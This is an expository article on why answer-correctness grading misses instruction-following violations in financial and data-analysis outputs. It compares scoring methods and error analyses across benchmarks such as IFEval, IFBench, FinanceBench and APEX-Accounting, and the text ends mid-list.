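# Detecting subtle instruction-following violations that answer-correctness checks miss

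## Why a correct answer can still break the instructions

In professional work, a prompt to a large language model usually includes instructions as well as a question. An analyst who asks for a profit margin from a company's accounts may also want it to one decimal place, with the page it came from, and without any opinion on whether to buy the shares. Many benchmarks for financial questions score only the figure, so a model can earn full marks without following most of the analyst's instructions.

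Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, treat getting the core output right (task accuracy) and following the rules about its format, style or structure (compliance) as separate abilities. In their example, a model asked to summarize a business document in under 100 words could write a good summary that is too long, or a bad one that meets the limit.

### Terms and a worked example

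A *constraint* is one requirement in the instructions that an output either meets or breaks, such as "round to one decimal place". A *violation* is an output's failure to meet a constraint that applies to it. Some constraints are conditional, so a missing warning is a violation only if the facts required one. A violation is *subtle* when the output still looks complete and competent, often with the right final answer. *Answer correctness* is whether the final answer matches a reference answer, within any tolerance the grader allows.

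In an invented case, a company's free cash flow, the cash left over from operations after capital spending, is $248.6m on revenue of $2,000m, a margin of 12.43%, down from 15.1% the year before. The company has restated its accounts, meaning it has corrected figures it published earlier. The prompt contains a request for the margin and five constraints, and the model's response is: "Free cash flow margin was 12.43%, against 15.1% a year earlier. Cash generation remains solid and the shares look attractive."

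| Constraint | The reply | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Round to one decimal place | Gives 12.43% | No |
| Use the restated figures | Uses them | Yes |
| Cite the page | Cites nothing | No |
| Make no investment recommendation | Calls the shares attractive | No |
| Open with a warning if the margin fell by more than two points | The margin fell by 2.67 points; no warning | No |

If the reference answer is 12.4% and the check allows for ordinary rounding, the reply scores 1 on answer correctness. *Constraint-level accuracy*, the share of all constraints that the output met, is 1/5. *Prompt-level accuracy*, the share of prompts for which the output met every constraint, is 0 for this prompt, and would still be 0 if the reply had missed only the citation.

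Both measures come from IFEval, the benchmark in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), where the first is called instruction-level accuracy. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses the same pair but first checks the language of the reply. A reply in the wrong language scores zero, however many explicit instructions it follows. The names vary between papers. Purpura and colleagues use "prompt-level accuracy" for the fraction of constraints met in each response, averaged over responses, so the reply above would score 0.2 under their definition and 0 under IFEval's. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking the formula behind each one.

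### How answer-only grading works

*Answer-only grading* compares only the output's final answer with a reference. For example, one question in *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) is about Boeing's cost of goods sold for the 2022 financial year "in USD millions", and its reference answer is $63,078 million. The full dataset has 10,231 questions about companies listed in the United States, each with an answer, a passage of evidence and its page number. Later studies have mostly used the 150 questions that were released publicly.

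Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, ran the 150 questions on an agent, a language model that can search documents and use tools over many steps before it answers. Their grading goes like this:

1. The agent receives a question, searches a collection of 366 company filings and writes a final answer.
2. A second language model, the judge, receives that answer and the reference answer. It does not receive the question, the filing, the evidence page or the agent's working.
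3. The judge decides whether the two answers mean the same. Differences of phrasing or layout do not count against the agent, nor does the same amount expressed in another unit, nor "harmless rounding". The answer fails if the amount, its sign or its unit is wrong, if it leaves out something essential or contains a contradiction, or if the agent declined to answer or wrote nothing.
4. The judge returns yes or no, and the score is the average over questions and repeated runs.

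With its original settings the agent scored 73.2% over five runs of each question.

When the invented reply goes through the same steps, the judge compares "12.43%" with "12.4%". The difference is 0.03 percentage points, which is harmless rounding on any ordinary reading, so the verdict is yes. The comparison does not include the remark about the shares. Providing the whole reply would not help much either, because the judge still would not have the prompt, which contains the requirement to cite a page.

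In the same experiment, the best-scoring version of the agent had extra guidance to write out its calculation and state the requested precision before answering. A financial reviewer would want both, but under this grader they could raise the score only by making the number right more often.

Grading on FinanceBench was originally broader. Islam and colleagues had members of the research team label 2,400 replies by hand, 150 from each of 16 model set-ups. They accepted answers in billions when the question specified millions, and allowed very small rounding errors. But they marked a right answer incorrect if its logic or calculations explicitly contradicted the reference evidence. A grader that receives only two short answers can't apply that rule. The dataset also records a page number for every entry, which a program could compare with a cited page, but the judge of Zhu and colleagues doesn't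 receive it.

Other graders have written rules that each ignore at least one of the constraints in the example. *AIDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, tells its judge to accept different numbers of decimals if the values match after rounding, so an answer can break the one-decimal rule and still pass. In one of the finance evaluations in *Mint-Agent* (2026), formatting, ordering and writing style do not affect a match, so it makes no difference whether the warning comes first. The judge in *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), which grades answers about companies' regulatory filings, penalises only direct contradictions of the reference, so it would not penalise an answer for adding "the shares look attractive". The general-purpose judge prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) grades the final answer "disregarding any intermediate reasoning or explanation", which is where a citation would normally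 appear.

There are reasons for this leniency. The FINSKILLOPS judge doesn't see the full retrieved evidence, so it cannot distinguish unsupported additions from correct ones, which is why it is instructed to let additions pass. In *Finance Agent Benchmark*, Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) focus on false negatives, right answers that a grader marks wrong, because they consider these the more common mistake when language models grade. Leniency about form is a sensible way to address that problem, but it also removes the requirements about form from the score.

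A stricter grader can catch more of these violations by counting instructions about presentation as part of correctness. *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) tests agents on 150 questions about American company filings with a judge that does receive the question. For numerical questions, the judge adds up four parts: 0.60 for the number, 0.25 for units and scale, 0.10 for giving one clear final figure and 0.05 for the absence of contradictions. If the question specifies millions and the reply gives billions, the rules set both the units and number parts to zero, so the reply can get at most 0.15, whereas Islam and colleagues would have passed it.

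The same rules treat rounding differently. When the question specifies one decimal place, the judge accepts any value within 0.05. The invented reply is off by 0.03, so it gets full marks for the number and the units. At worst, it loses 0.05 from its score under a rule about extra figures, for also mentioning 15.1%. The judge's rules take the rounding instruction into account but cannot enforce it, because a tolerance tests how close the value is, not how many digits are printed. The citation, the recommendation and the warning are not scored.

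### What an answer-only score can register

An answer-only grader computes its score from the extracted answer and the reference, so two outputs with the same extracted answer get the same score, whatever else they contain. If an instruction violation leaves the extracted answer unchanged or moves it by less than the tolerance, the score is the same as it would be without the violation, however carefully the grader compares the answer with the reference.

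Some violations change the number in the answer. A model that reads the wrong column and reports the previous year's margin answers 15.1%, and the grader rejects it. A model that ignores the restatement may also get the number wrong. If the company had first published a free cash flow of $262m on the same revenue, for example, the old figures would give 13.1%. Errors of period, company, accounting basis or scale tend to change the number because the constraint helps define which number is right. Omitting a disclosure, adding an unwanted recommendation or leaving out a source doesn't change the number. Neither does skipping an approval, which may leave no trace in the reply.

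Whether an answer check catches a violation depends on the data as well as the type of constraint. Suppose the company had originally reported a profit of $254.2m on revenue of $2,050m. The old figures would then give a margin of 12.4%, the same as the restated figures after rounding, so a model that used the wrong accounts would score 1 despite committing the same violation that produced 13.1%. A benchmark author who wants answer-only grading to enforce "use the restated figures" has to choose cases in which the restatement changes the answer by more than the tolerance.

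A failing score is also ambiguous. An answer of 15.1% might come from the wrong year, an arithmetic slip or an invented figure, and the grader gives all three a zero. Even when answer-only grading catches a violation, it doesn't distinguish the violation from other errors.

In some tasks, giving the correct answer is itself the violation. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests small models on the same questions under two instructions, a standard one and a non-standard one that a model violates if it still gives the ground-truth answer. Answer-only grading would mark those violations as correct. The paper's instruction-following failure rate is the share of questions answered correctly under the standard instruction for which the model gives the ground-truth answer again under the non-standard one. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under the standard instruction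 and repeats the right answer to 20 of those 80 under the non-standard one, the rate is 25%. The rate leaves out the other 20 questions because a model that could solve nothing would hardly ever give the ground-truth answer under either instruction, and would therefore look obedient.

The argument shows what an answer-correctness score can measure, but not how often models commit violations that the score misses. Experiments are also needed to tell whether the models with the best answers follow instructions best. If they do, a ranking based on answers alone would be roughly right for both.

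### Why prompt-level accuracy falls quickly

Scoring the constraints directly raises a different problem, because the share of constraints met can be much higher than the share of replies that meet all of them. Suppose a prompt has five constraints, and a model meets each one 95% of the time, with independent failures. The chance that a reply meets all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so nearly a quarter of the replies contain a violation even though constraint-level accuracy is 95%.

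| Rate for each constraint | 5 constraints | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 45% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 2% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.02% |

The result assumes that constraints fail independently, but it does not depend heavily on that assumption when there are few constraints. Suppose five constraints each fail in 5% of replies. The share of replies that satisfy all five is 75% if no two constraints fail in the same reply, and 95% if they always fail together. Independence gives a figure close to the bottom of that range. Clustered failures, for example because a model occasionally misses the whole list, would raise prompt-level accuracy without changing constraint-level accuracy.

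*SWE-IF* (2025), which tests whether models follow instructions while writing code, found that even the best models score below 90 on a single instruction. With three or more instructions, most advanced models score below 50 when an answer must follow all of them to count. The paper explains this drop by the multiplication of the success rates for each instruction. If those rates are independent, a rate of about 79% per instruction gives about 50% for three. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) put between 10 and 160 rules in a prompt and used a program to check each one. By 80 rules, almost no answers from any of the five models followed every rule.

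That last result may be less bad than it sounds. If almost every answer breaks at least one rule, the average is at least about one violation per answer, and an answer that breaks one of 80 rules still follows 98.75% of them. The models may have done much worse than that, but a prompt-level score near zero cannot show the difference. With that many rules, the constraint-level score still separates models, while the prompt-level score does not.

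The table is probably too optimistic in another way, because it assumes the rate for each constraint stays the same as the list grows. *Instruction Capacity* reviews earlier work and concludes that models follow instructions less well when there are more instructions, longer inputs or longer answers, and that an instruction's position in the list also matters. A rate measured with one instruction at a time, such as the one *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured for GPT-4o, is therefore likely too high a starting point for the multiplication.

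For professional work, the two measures mislead in different ways. Prompt-level accuracy gives the same zero to the invented reply, which broke four constraints, and to one whose only fault was a missing page number. Constraint-level accuracy lets a model offset a forbidden recommendation by meeting four trivial constraints. Prompt-level accuracy is closer to what a manager needs to know before sending a document out, provided that every constraint on the list matters. Constraint-level accuracy is more useful for finding out what went wrong.

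### Where checking the answer is enough

Answer-only grading has lasted because it takes little effort, is fairly objective and makes systems easy to compare. One short call to a judge, or a few lines of code, replaces the kind of reading that Islam and colleagues did 2,400 times. The reference answers stay the same from one year's models to the next, and for many questions they leave little to dispute. *AgenticRAG* (2026), which tests document search on FinanceBench, calls the questions about financial metrics straightforward to verify because each has a single unambiguous answer. However, Islam and colleagues concede that some of their reference answers are valid but contestable, for instance on whether a company counts as capital-intensive, where several kinds of evidence could support a view.

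Correctness also comes first in practice. A reply that opens with the required warning, cites the page and gives a single decimal is useless if the number is for the wrong company. That reply would still pass a check that scores only the constraints, which is as incomplete as a check that scores only the answer.

Checking the answer is enough when every constraint in the prompt helps determine the answer. One question in the benchmark by Bigeard and colleagues asks for Salesforce's revenue in the quarter that ended on 31 December 2024. Getting the company, the measure or the period wrong will normally change the number. They consider direct comparison sufficient for plain figures like this, and they use separate criteria and a check for contradictions when the expert's answer has several points. *JFinBench* (2026), built from Japanese financial certification exams, also varies its grading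 by answer type. It uses pattern matching for multiple choice, a judge of equivalence for short answers, partial credit for forms with up to about 40 blanks, and a list of key points for essays. Answer-only grading is also enough when the output feeds a spreadsheet cell that takes one value and discards the surrounding text, as long as the cell does its own rounding.

The length of the expected answer is a poor guide to whether a task belongs in this class. In *BigFinanceBench* (2026), a set of 928 financial research questions, 70% of the reference answers have at most 20 characters and the median has nine. The experts who wrote the questions still gave each one an average of 16.9 grading criteria.

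## Kinds of violation found in error analyses of financial and data work

In an error analysis, researchers take outputs that scored badly on a benchmark and sort them by what went wrong. Four analyses from 2026 cover accounting, company filings, data analysis and financial charts. They are a good source for the kinds of violation that occur in professional work, but their counts are harder to use because the researchers distinguish broken instructions from reasoning mistakes differently.

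### How often instructions get the blame

Failures to follow instructions account for a small share of errors in bookkeeping. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks, such as reconciling two ledgers, set in ten invented companies. Accountants wrote a rubric of separate yes-or-no criteria for each task, and the best model met 56.4% of the criteria. Experts read low-scoring runs, confirmed that the model had erred, and worked with the authors on a list of 39 types of failure. A language model then used the list to sort 74 low-scoring runs from the three best models. It attributed 53 runs to mistakes in reasoning, 10 in gathering information, 8 in following instructions and 3 in planning.

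Five of the eight runs ignored a requirement in the prompt, a type that includes using the wrong period, business segment or entity. The other three missed an implicit instruction. The list also has types for putting competing instructions in the wrong order of priority and for overlooking a word such as "not" or "excluding", but no run fell under either. The eight runs are 11% of the 74 failures, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 20% if the 74 were a random sample of such failures.

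The 11% is probably an undercount even for these 74 runs, because each run has only one recorded cause. A run that misapplied an accounting rule and also ignored the rounding instruction would count only as a reasoning failure. In five of the reasoning failures, the model identified an if/then rule and then misapplied or ignored it. These could just as well count as broken instructions, which would bring the total to 13 (18%). In another case, Claude Fable 5 released a restricted balance of $15,000 because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written authorisation. Benchek and colleagues discuss this as faulty reasoning, though the charity's finance manager would more likely call it a missing approval.

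The numbers are much larger for company filings. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about American filings. A third of the questions concern a single passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. Three model judges graded every answer and classified the errors in those that fell short, using 13 types based on failed outputs. Even when the models were given the right passages, the judges did not accept about 105,000 of the 127,500 answers as fully correct.

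Several of the 13 error types describe unmet requirements, including rounding and percentage-point errors, errors in units, scales or currencies, and use of the wrong fiscal year or quarter. On questions about change over time, using the wrong period accounts for 5.03% of errors. Misunderstanding the intent of the question accounts for 35.38%, often because the model summarised each year separately when the question was about the trend. All the figures in such a summary can be correct even though it isn't what the analyst requested.

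However, these are counts of error labels, not of bad answers. Jiang and colleagues keep an error type if any of the three judges assigns it, so one bad answer can add to several totals, and a single judge that assigns a type too readily can inflate its total.

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests data analysis over long conversations of about 33 requests each. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sorted 3,207 wrong answers from five models by type of error. It had the agents' code and the reference code as well as the answers, so it could see which filter or formula an agent had used. Between 52% and 69% of each model's failures came from managing a long conversation, such as restoring the wrong earlier version of the analysis. The remaining 31% to 48% includes errors in instruction following, statistical reasoning, planning and coding, grouped together.

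Human annotators labelled 200 of the cases without seeing Codex's labels and agreed with it on 81.5%. Agreement was weaker on some of the smaller classes, so macro-F1, which weights every class equally, was only 0.62. The overall split is therefore more reliable than the exact size of any one class.

In *FinMTM*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 11,133 questions about financial charts and documents, in Chinese and English. They describe the types of failure in low-scoring conversations but do not count them. These include using inconsistent units and scales, mistaking a local high point on a chart for the overall high, and failing to revise conclusions after the user changes a premise. With long documents, models often failed to find support on the specified pages and gave incomplete or spurious citations.

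### The same violation under different labels

Suppose a user wants all percentages to one decimal place and the agent gives two. Under the labelling rules of Xu and colleagues, the error type depends on how this came about:

- If the current request contains the rule and the agent ignores it, the error is one of instruction following.
- If the rule appeared only in an earlier request and the agent has forgotten it, the error is one of context memory.
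- If the agent tried to apply the rule but its rounding code has a bug, the error is one of coding.

The user gets the same table in all three cases. The distinction helps developers, since better memory would not fix a rounding bug, but it means that the instruction-following class contains only some of the violations. Others fall into the memory class because Xu and colleagues deliberately removed some reminders of earlier filters and definitions from later requests. The instruction-following class is also too broad, because it includes empty and off-topic replies, which are obvious failures.

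Benchek and colleagues use yet another classification. They file a wrong output format under communication and a misapplied if/then rule under reasoning, so their eight instruction failures include neither. The "instruction following" rows of the two studies therefore cover different kinds of error.

### Nine kinds of violation

A typology that works across studies has to classify violations by the requirement the output failed to meet rather than by cause. The four analyses and the constraints in ordinary financial prompts suggest nine kinds of violation.

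| Kind | Example of a violation | Would answer-only grading catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and units | The prompt asks for a change in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point); the reply says 2.67 percentage points, not 267 basis points | Sometimes. It depends on the tolerance and on whether the grader accepts other units |
| Scope: period, entity, population | The prompt asks for European revenue; the reply gives revenue for the whole group | Sometimes, and in practice usually, because a different scope normally has a different figure |
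| Prescribed method | The prompt says to divide profit by average equity; the reply uses year-end equity | Sometimes. The two results must differ by more than the tolerance |
| Required content | The reply gives the right debt figure but no page number | Never, if the reference answer is only the figure |
| Forbidden content | A note that must not give advice calls the shares cheap | Never, if the grader looks only at the figure |
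| Form and order | A list of subsidiaries is alphabetical instead of in order of revenue | Sometimes. The order must be part of the reference answer |
| Conditional rules | The prompt requires a warning if debt exceeds four times earnings; it is 4.2 times and there is no warning | Sometimes. A rule that changes the figure can show up, but one that adds text cannot |
| Implicit professional requirements | Group revenue includes sales between the group's own subsidiaries, which accountants remove | Sometimes. This omission changes the total, but failing to mention doubtful data would not |
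| Process | An agent posts a correct journal entry without the required approval | Never for a skipped approval; sometimes for a skipped check that lets a wrong figure through |

No kind of violation always shows in the answer, because it depends on the data, as with the restated accounts earlier. Scope violations come closest, but a company with no sales outside Europe has the same European and group revenue. Using the wrong method can change the answer only slightly. If profit is $30m and equity grew from $196m to $200m during the year, return on equity is 15.2% with average equity and 15.0% with year-end equity.

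The grader's strictness with numbers matters most for precision violations. The answer judge in LongDS-Bench has instructions to compare numbers exactly and never round them, so 0.12 fails against 0.125. It would also reject the 12.43% in the earlier free cash flow example. But it ignores trailing decimal zeros, so if the margin were exactly 12.4%, "12.40%" would pass despite an instruction to give one decimal place. The judge checks the order of a ranking when the question requires one, but it ignores extra information, so a correct figure passes even with a forbidden remark beside it.

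A rubric may not catch violations of instructions about method. One published task in APEX-Accounting is a reconciliation of costs that a law firm had advanced to its clients. It ends with instructions to round all amounts to two decimal places and not to round intermediate values. The rubric has 24 criteria, but the benchmark's design rules limit every criterion to the final answer, so a model that rounded at every step would lose marks only if the rounding changed a final amount enough to matter.

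The evidence for the nine kinds is uneven. Precision, units and scope appear in several of the analyses under various names. LongDS-Bench adds prescribed formulas, filters and sorting rules, FinMTM adds citations, and APEX-Accounting adds if/then rules, implicit instructions and an approval (for the restricted donation). There is almost no evidence for forbidden content. The nearest type is overlooking a "not" or an "excluding", and none of the 74 accounting runs fell under it. Models may rarely include what they have been told to leave out. But if a forbidden remark doesn't lower the score, a reply with no other fault scores well and is left out of an error analysis of low-scoring outputs.

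### Hard cases

If a prompt asks for revenue in fiscal 2024 and the reply gives the figure for fiscal 2023, the mistake can be both a violation and a reasoning error, since "violation" describes the output and "reasoning error" describes how the model got there. The model may have ignored the year, misread a column, or confused the fiscal year with the calendar year, which is easy to do when a company's fiscal 2024 ends in January 2024. In each case, the output still violates the prompt because it covers the wrong period. Benchek and colleagues include the time period among the requirements that a model can ignore, whereas Jiang and colleagues list a wrong fiscal year among the numerical and semantic errors specific to finance. Both classifications are reasonable for describing a cause.

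Some wrong answers have to be classed as errors of fact rather than instruction violations, or every wrong number would violate the instruction to give the right one. In one failure that Jiang and colleagues describe, the question concerned a company's geographic revenue over two years. The model found the right percentages, 70% and 65%, but attached each to the wrong year. The reply is better described as an error of fact because it kept to the scope of the question, covering the company and both years, but gave false information about them.

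Xu and colleagues classify an error as both instruction following and statistical reasoning when the current request states the population for a percentile, ranking or cutoff and the agent uses a different one. Suppose a request is for a fund's percentile among all 200 funds in a dataset, but the agent calculates it among the 40 funds shortlisted in an earlier step. A fund that beats 190 of the 200 but only 30 of the 40 would be placed at the 75th percentile instead of the 95th. The agent has broken an explicit instruction and misunderstood what the percentile measures.

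The rule works because Codex records both a primary type, which is the most direct cause, and a list of every type that applies to each wrong answer. The fund example is listed under both instruction following and statistical reasoning, but only one can be its primary type. That is instruction following if Codex judges that the agent disregarded the stated population, and statistical reasoning if Codex judges that the agent misunderstood the measure. The choice can be nearly arbitrary, and a total based only on primary types leaves out instruction-following violations that Codex filed under another cause.

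Inherited errors are harder to classify. An agent may rank a shortlist exactly as requested, even though the shortlist is wrong because of a mistake ten requests earlier. Xu and colleagues call this a cascade error if the current step adds no new mistake. The current step breaks no instruction, but if the original mistake was to ignore a filter, every later answer that depends on the shortlist also reflects that violation. This could count as one violation if the unit is the instruction or ten if it is the answer, so published rates should be reported with the unit used.

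When a requirement is implicit, it can be unclear whether there was an instruction at all. The prompts in APEX-Accounting deliberately leave out methods that a competent accountant would already know, so a request to prepare an accrual carries the usual accounting rules with it. A grader could therefore mistake a personal preference for a professional norm. Benchek and colleagues have some evidence against this. Independent experts solved 20 of the tasks from scratch, with only the prompt and the company's files, and their answers disagreed with the reference on 3 of 276 criteria. Professional norms in month-end bookkeeping seem settled enough to grade, but those for investment memos may not be, because competent analysts disagree about what a good memo has to contain.

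### Violations inside accepted answers

All four analyses concentrate on outputs that scored badly, so they provide little evidence about violations in outputs that scored well. In LongDS-Bench, Codex examined only answers that the answer judge had marked wrong. If an agent used a forbidden filter but happened to get the right number, its answer was left out of the pool of 3,207. The pool also omits some ordinary errors. When human annotators checked a sample of the judge's decisions under the same grading rules, they rejected about a tenth of the answers it had accepted.

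The scoring procedure in Fin-RATE can even discard errors that the judges have found. It converts each judge's verdict into a number (5 for correct, 3 for partly correct, 1 for incorrect and 0 for a failure to answer) and takes a weighted average. For questions that compare companies or years, GPT-5 has a weight of 0.74 and the other two judges share the remaining 0.26. Suppose GPT-5 rates an answer correct, while the other two rate it partly correct and assign an error label for a wrong fiscal quarter. The average is 0.74 × 5 + 0.26 × 3 = 4.48. Anything from 4 to 5 counts as correct, so the procedure deletes all error labels on the answer, including the one that two of the three judges assigned.

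Giving GPT-5's verdict more weight is sensible, because it agreed with human graders on about 90% of these questions, against 81% to 85% for the other two judges. Overruling them will often remove a false alarm. But the published distribution of errors doesn't cover violations in the roughly 22,700 answers counted as correct.

This skews the mix of violations as well as the total. In an invented example, a grader rejects 400 of 1,000 answers. Among the rejected answers, 40 are for the wrong period and 20 lack a required citation. Among the 600 accepted answers, none is for the wrong period but 90 lack the citation. An analysis of the rejected answers would find wrong periods to be twice as common as missing citations, although missing citations are nearly three times as common across all 1,000 answers. An error analysis will therefore tend to overstate the importance of violations that change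 the answer and understate how common the others are.

APEX-Accounting has some protection against this, because its rubrics can fail an output for more than a wrong number. But its task selection probably favours difficult reasoning over simple tasks with easily forgotten instructions, because Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks and kept those from the companies that three leading models found hardest. They also removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification. Those tasks would have tested whether a model stops when it should, which is a large part of what approval rules require.

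FinMTM's scoring comes closest to checking for violations in otherwise good answers. Half of a conversation's score is the average quality of the individual replies, and the other half comes from a checklist for the whole conversation. The largest Qwen model without extended reasoning averaged 79 out of 100 on the individual replies but 52 on the checklists. The gap shows that good replies don't guarantee a good conversation, but it doesn't measure violations, because the checklists also cover accuracy and memory and the two scales may differ in strictness.

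The benchmark also has strict citation and format rules for long documents. Zhang and colleagues defend these as typical of compliance work, but concede that the rules may underrate a model whose response is right in substance and fails only on protocol. The best model scored 48.5 on the long-document conversations and 87.5 on simple comprehension. Some of that difference may come from missing citations rather than misunderstood documents, and the combined score does not separate the two.

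## Benchmarks that check constraints with code

A benchmark can tell a missing citation from a misunderstood document by giving each constraint its own *code check*, a small program that tests whether an output meets that constraint. Code checks take almost no compute and give the same result every time. A benchmark of this kind has existed for finance since December 2025.

### From wording to pass or fail

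A code check starts from a template with a blank in it. For the free cash flow example, the template could be "Give every percentage to {N} decimal place(s)", where N is the parameter. The benchmark's author sets N to 1, which fixes both the sentence in the prompt and the value that the program receives. After that, the program needs only the reply:

```
check_decimals(reply, N):
    percentages = every number in reply directly followed by "%"
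    if percentages is empty:
        return FAIL
    for each p in percentages:
        if the count of digits after the decimal point in p is not N:
            return FAIL
    return PASS
```

The program extracts 12.43 and 15.1 from the invented reply, counts two decimal places in the first and returns FAIL. The answer-only judge accepted 12.43 because it treated the difference as harmless rounding. The program would pass a reply with 12.4% and 15.1%, but it would also pass one with 87.3%, because it never compares the figure with the accounts.

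The code also settles questions that the prompt leaves open. A reply that gives the margin only as "12.4 per cent" fails because the program looks for the % sign. A reply that mentions "the 5% notes due 2031" also fails, although that is the name of a bond. The author can add exceptions for both, but has to predict how models will phrase their replies.

Checking a conditional constraint also requires determining whether its condition is met. For example, the program needs both margins to tell whether "open with a warning if the margin fell by more than two points" applies. The author can work this out beforehand from the reference data, so the program only has to look for the warning.

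### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* proposed IFEval in 2023 as an alternative to human graders, who are slow and expensive, and to model judges, whose own mistakes distort the scores. IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. Typical constraints set a maximum word count, forbid certain keywords, require exactly N bullet points or ban commas.

To build the prompts, the researchers attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base prompt, such as a request for an essay. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and removed them. They then used a language model to reword the prompts, so that a model couldn't score well just by recognising one phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

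In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of IFEval prompts, and Google's smaller PaLM 2 S did so in 43.1%. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 95.9% for GPT-5. Developers still report IFEval scores, but the scores are now so high that the benchmark can do little to distinguish the leading models.

IFEval's checking program may cover only a small part of a prompt. One example prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests the name, the location and the year in less than 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so a reply with the wrong builder or no year would pass.

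### Strict and loose scoring

*Strict scoring* runs the check on the output as the model wrote it. *Loose scoring* also accepts an output that passes after small clean-ups. Suppose the reply must open with the words "Margin warning", but the model writes "Here is the analysis you requested:" on the first line and puts the warning on the second. The reply fails under strict scoring but passes under loose scoring, because the program deletes the first line and runs the check again.

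IFEval's loose scoring checks the original reply and seven edited versions of it. The edits remove the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, the first line, or the last line, alone and in every combination. A constraint counts as met if any of the eight versions passes. Switching from strict to loose scoring raised GPT-4's share of fully compliant replies from 76.9% to 79.3%, a gain of 13 prompts.

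Loose scoring corrects some unfair failures but also lets real violations through. The IFEval paper gives the example of a reply that breaks a word limit but passes once the program deletes a line. The effect could be worse for some constraints in finance. If a note must not recommend the shares and its last line is "The shares look attractive", deleting that line removes the violation from the text being checked, but the client would still receive it.

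The program also checks each constraint separately against the eight versions. For example, a reply might have 108 words when the limit is 100, with a five-word first line and a required 12-word disclaimer as its last line. Removing the last line leaves 96 words, which meets the limit, and the original version ends with the disclaimer. Both constraints therefore pass under loose scoring, although no single version meets both.

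Strict scores are more useful when an output goes directly to a client or into another program. Loose scores are better for judging whether a model understood the constraint but added pleasantries before or after its reply.

### IFBench

Models may score high on IFEval because they follow instructions well or because they have learned its 25 constraint templates. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) introduces IFBench, which uses 58 new types of constraint to test which explanation is right. The researchers collected some constraints from people who had tried them on models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only constraints that were easy to pair with a checking function.

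Most of the 300 prompts combine one of these constraints with a real request from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The researchers used unreleased WildChat requests, so models were unlikely to have trained on them. Human annotators confirmed that each constraint suited its request. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 256 prompts have one constraint and 44 have two.

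A few of the constraints would suit office work, such as a fixed date format or a template with headings for the answer, the conclusion and the outlook. Many would not, such as one that requires ten palindromes and another that allows only words whose length is a prime number.

Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute such gaps to models overfitting to IFEval's particular constraints. But they deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so the gap alone can't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. An earlier version of Tülu 3 scored 45% on IFBench's counting constraints but only 7% on its constraints on individual words, which suggests that difficulty matters a good deal.

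Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. In one, they trained a model on the test's constraint templates but with different numbers. For example, the training prompts set limits of 20 to 40 sentences, while the test used 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower than one trained on the test's own range. In another, adding IFEval's templates to the training data raised IFEval scores but made little difference on IFBench. The models evidently learned some things that were specific to the templates, and even to the numbers in them.

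Scores have risen a lot since then. In May 2026 Ai2, the research institute that developed IFBench, published results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. xAI's Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, recent Google models scored about 77% to 78%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. Grok 4.3 now leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard with 83.3%, which is 0.4 points ahead of second place, or roughly one prompt in 300. Artificial Analysis (2026) has moved its overall index of model ability towards agentic tasks, but it still publishes IFBench scores separately.

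The same results show that general ability is a poor guide to performance on these constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the overall index in May, level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On IFBench, Gemini scored 77.1%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. A gap of 18 points or more on 300 prompts is much too large to be chance. Ai2 quotes Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, who suggests that developers train models heavily on coding and tool use, and that gains there rarely improve instruction following. Claude's low score might also come from prioritizing a useful reply over a constraint that would make it worse, such as including ten palindromes. In that case, the score would be weak evidence of how well Claude follows a compliance rule.

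Sources disagree about how realistic IFBench is. Jackson considers it closer to real use than earlier tests because its prompts are casual and cover common tasks. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a company's in-house model, calls the prompts in both IFEval and IFBench synthetic and unrepresentative of real traffic. Both views are partly right, since the requests in IFBench come from real users but the constraints were added later.

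The company built its own benchmark from requests its systems had received. A language model extracted the constraints in each request and wrote a program to check them, and the pipeline then tested each program on separate cases. About a third of the requests remained, giving 1,000 prompts with around 1,800 checks. Many of the checks concern JSON, a format for passing data between programs, and test for required fields, value types and permitted ranges. Such constraints matter in finance when a model's output feeds another system. However, even this benchmark covers only requests that yielded a working program.

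### The same constraint in ten versions

A model can pass a check and then fail it when the prompt changes slightly. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with a word-count constraint and varied only that constraint. They combined "at least", "at most" and "around" with every multiple of ten from 50 to 800 words, which made 10,944 prompts. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave erratic results. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many replies fail.

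They then built IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of the 541 IFEval prompts, three of each kind:

- *Rephrasing* keeps the task and the constraints but changes the wording.
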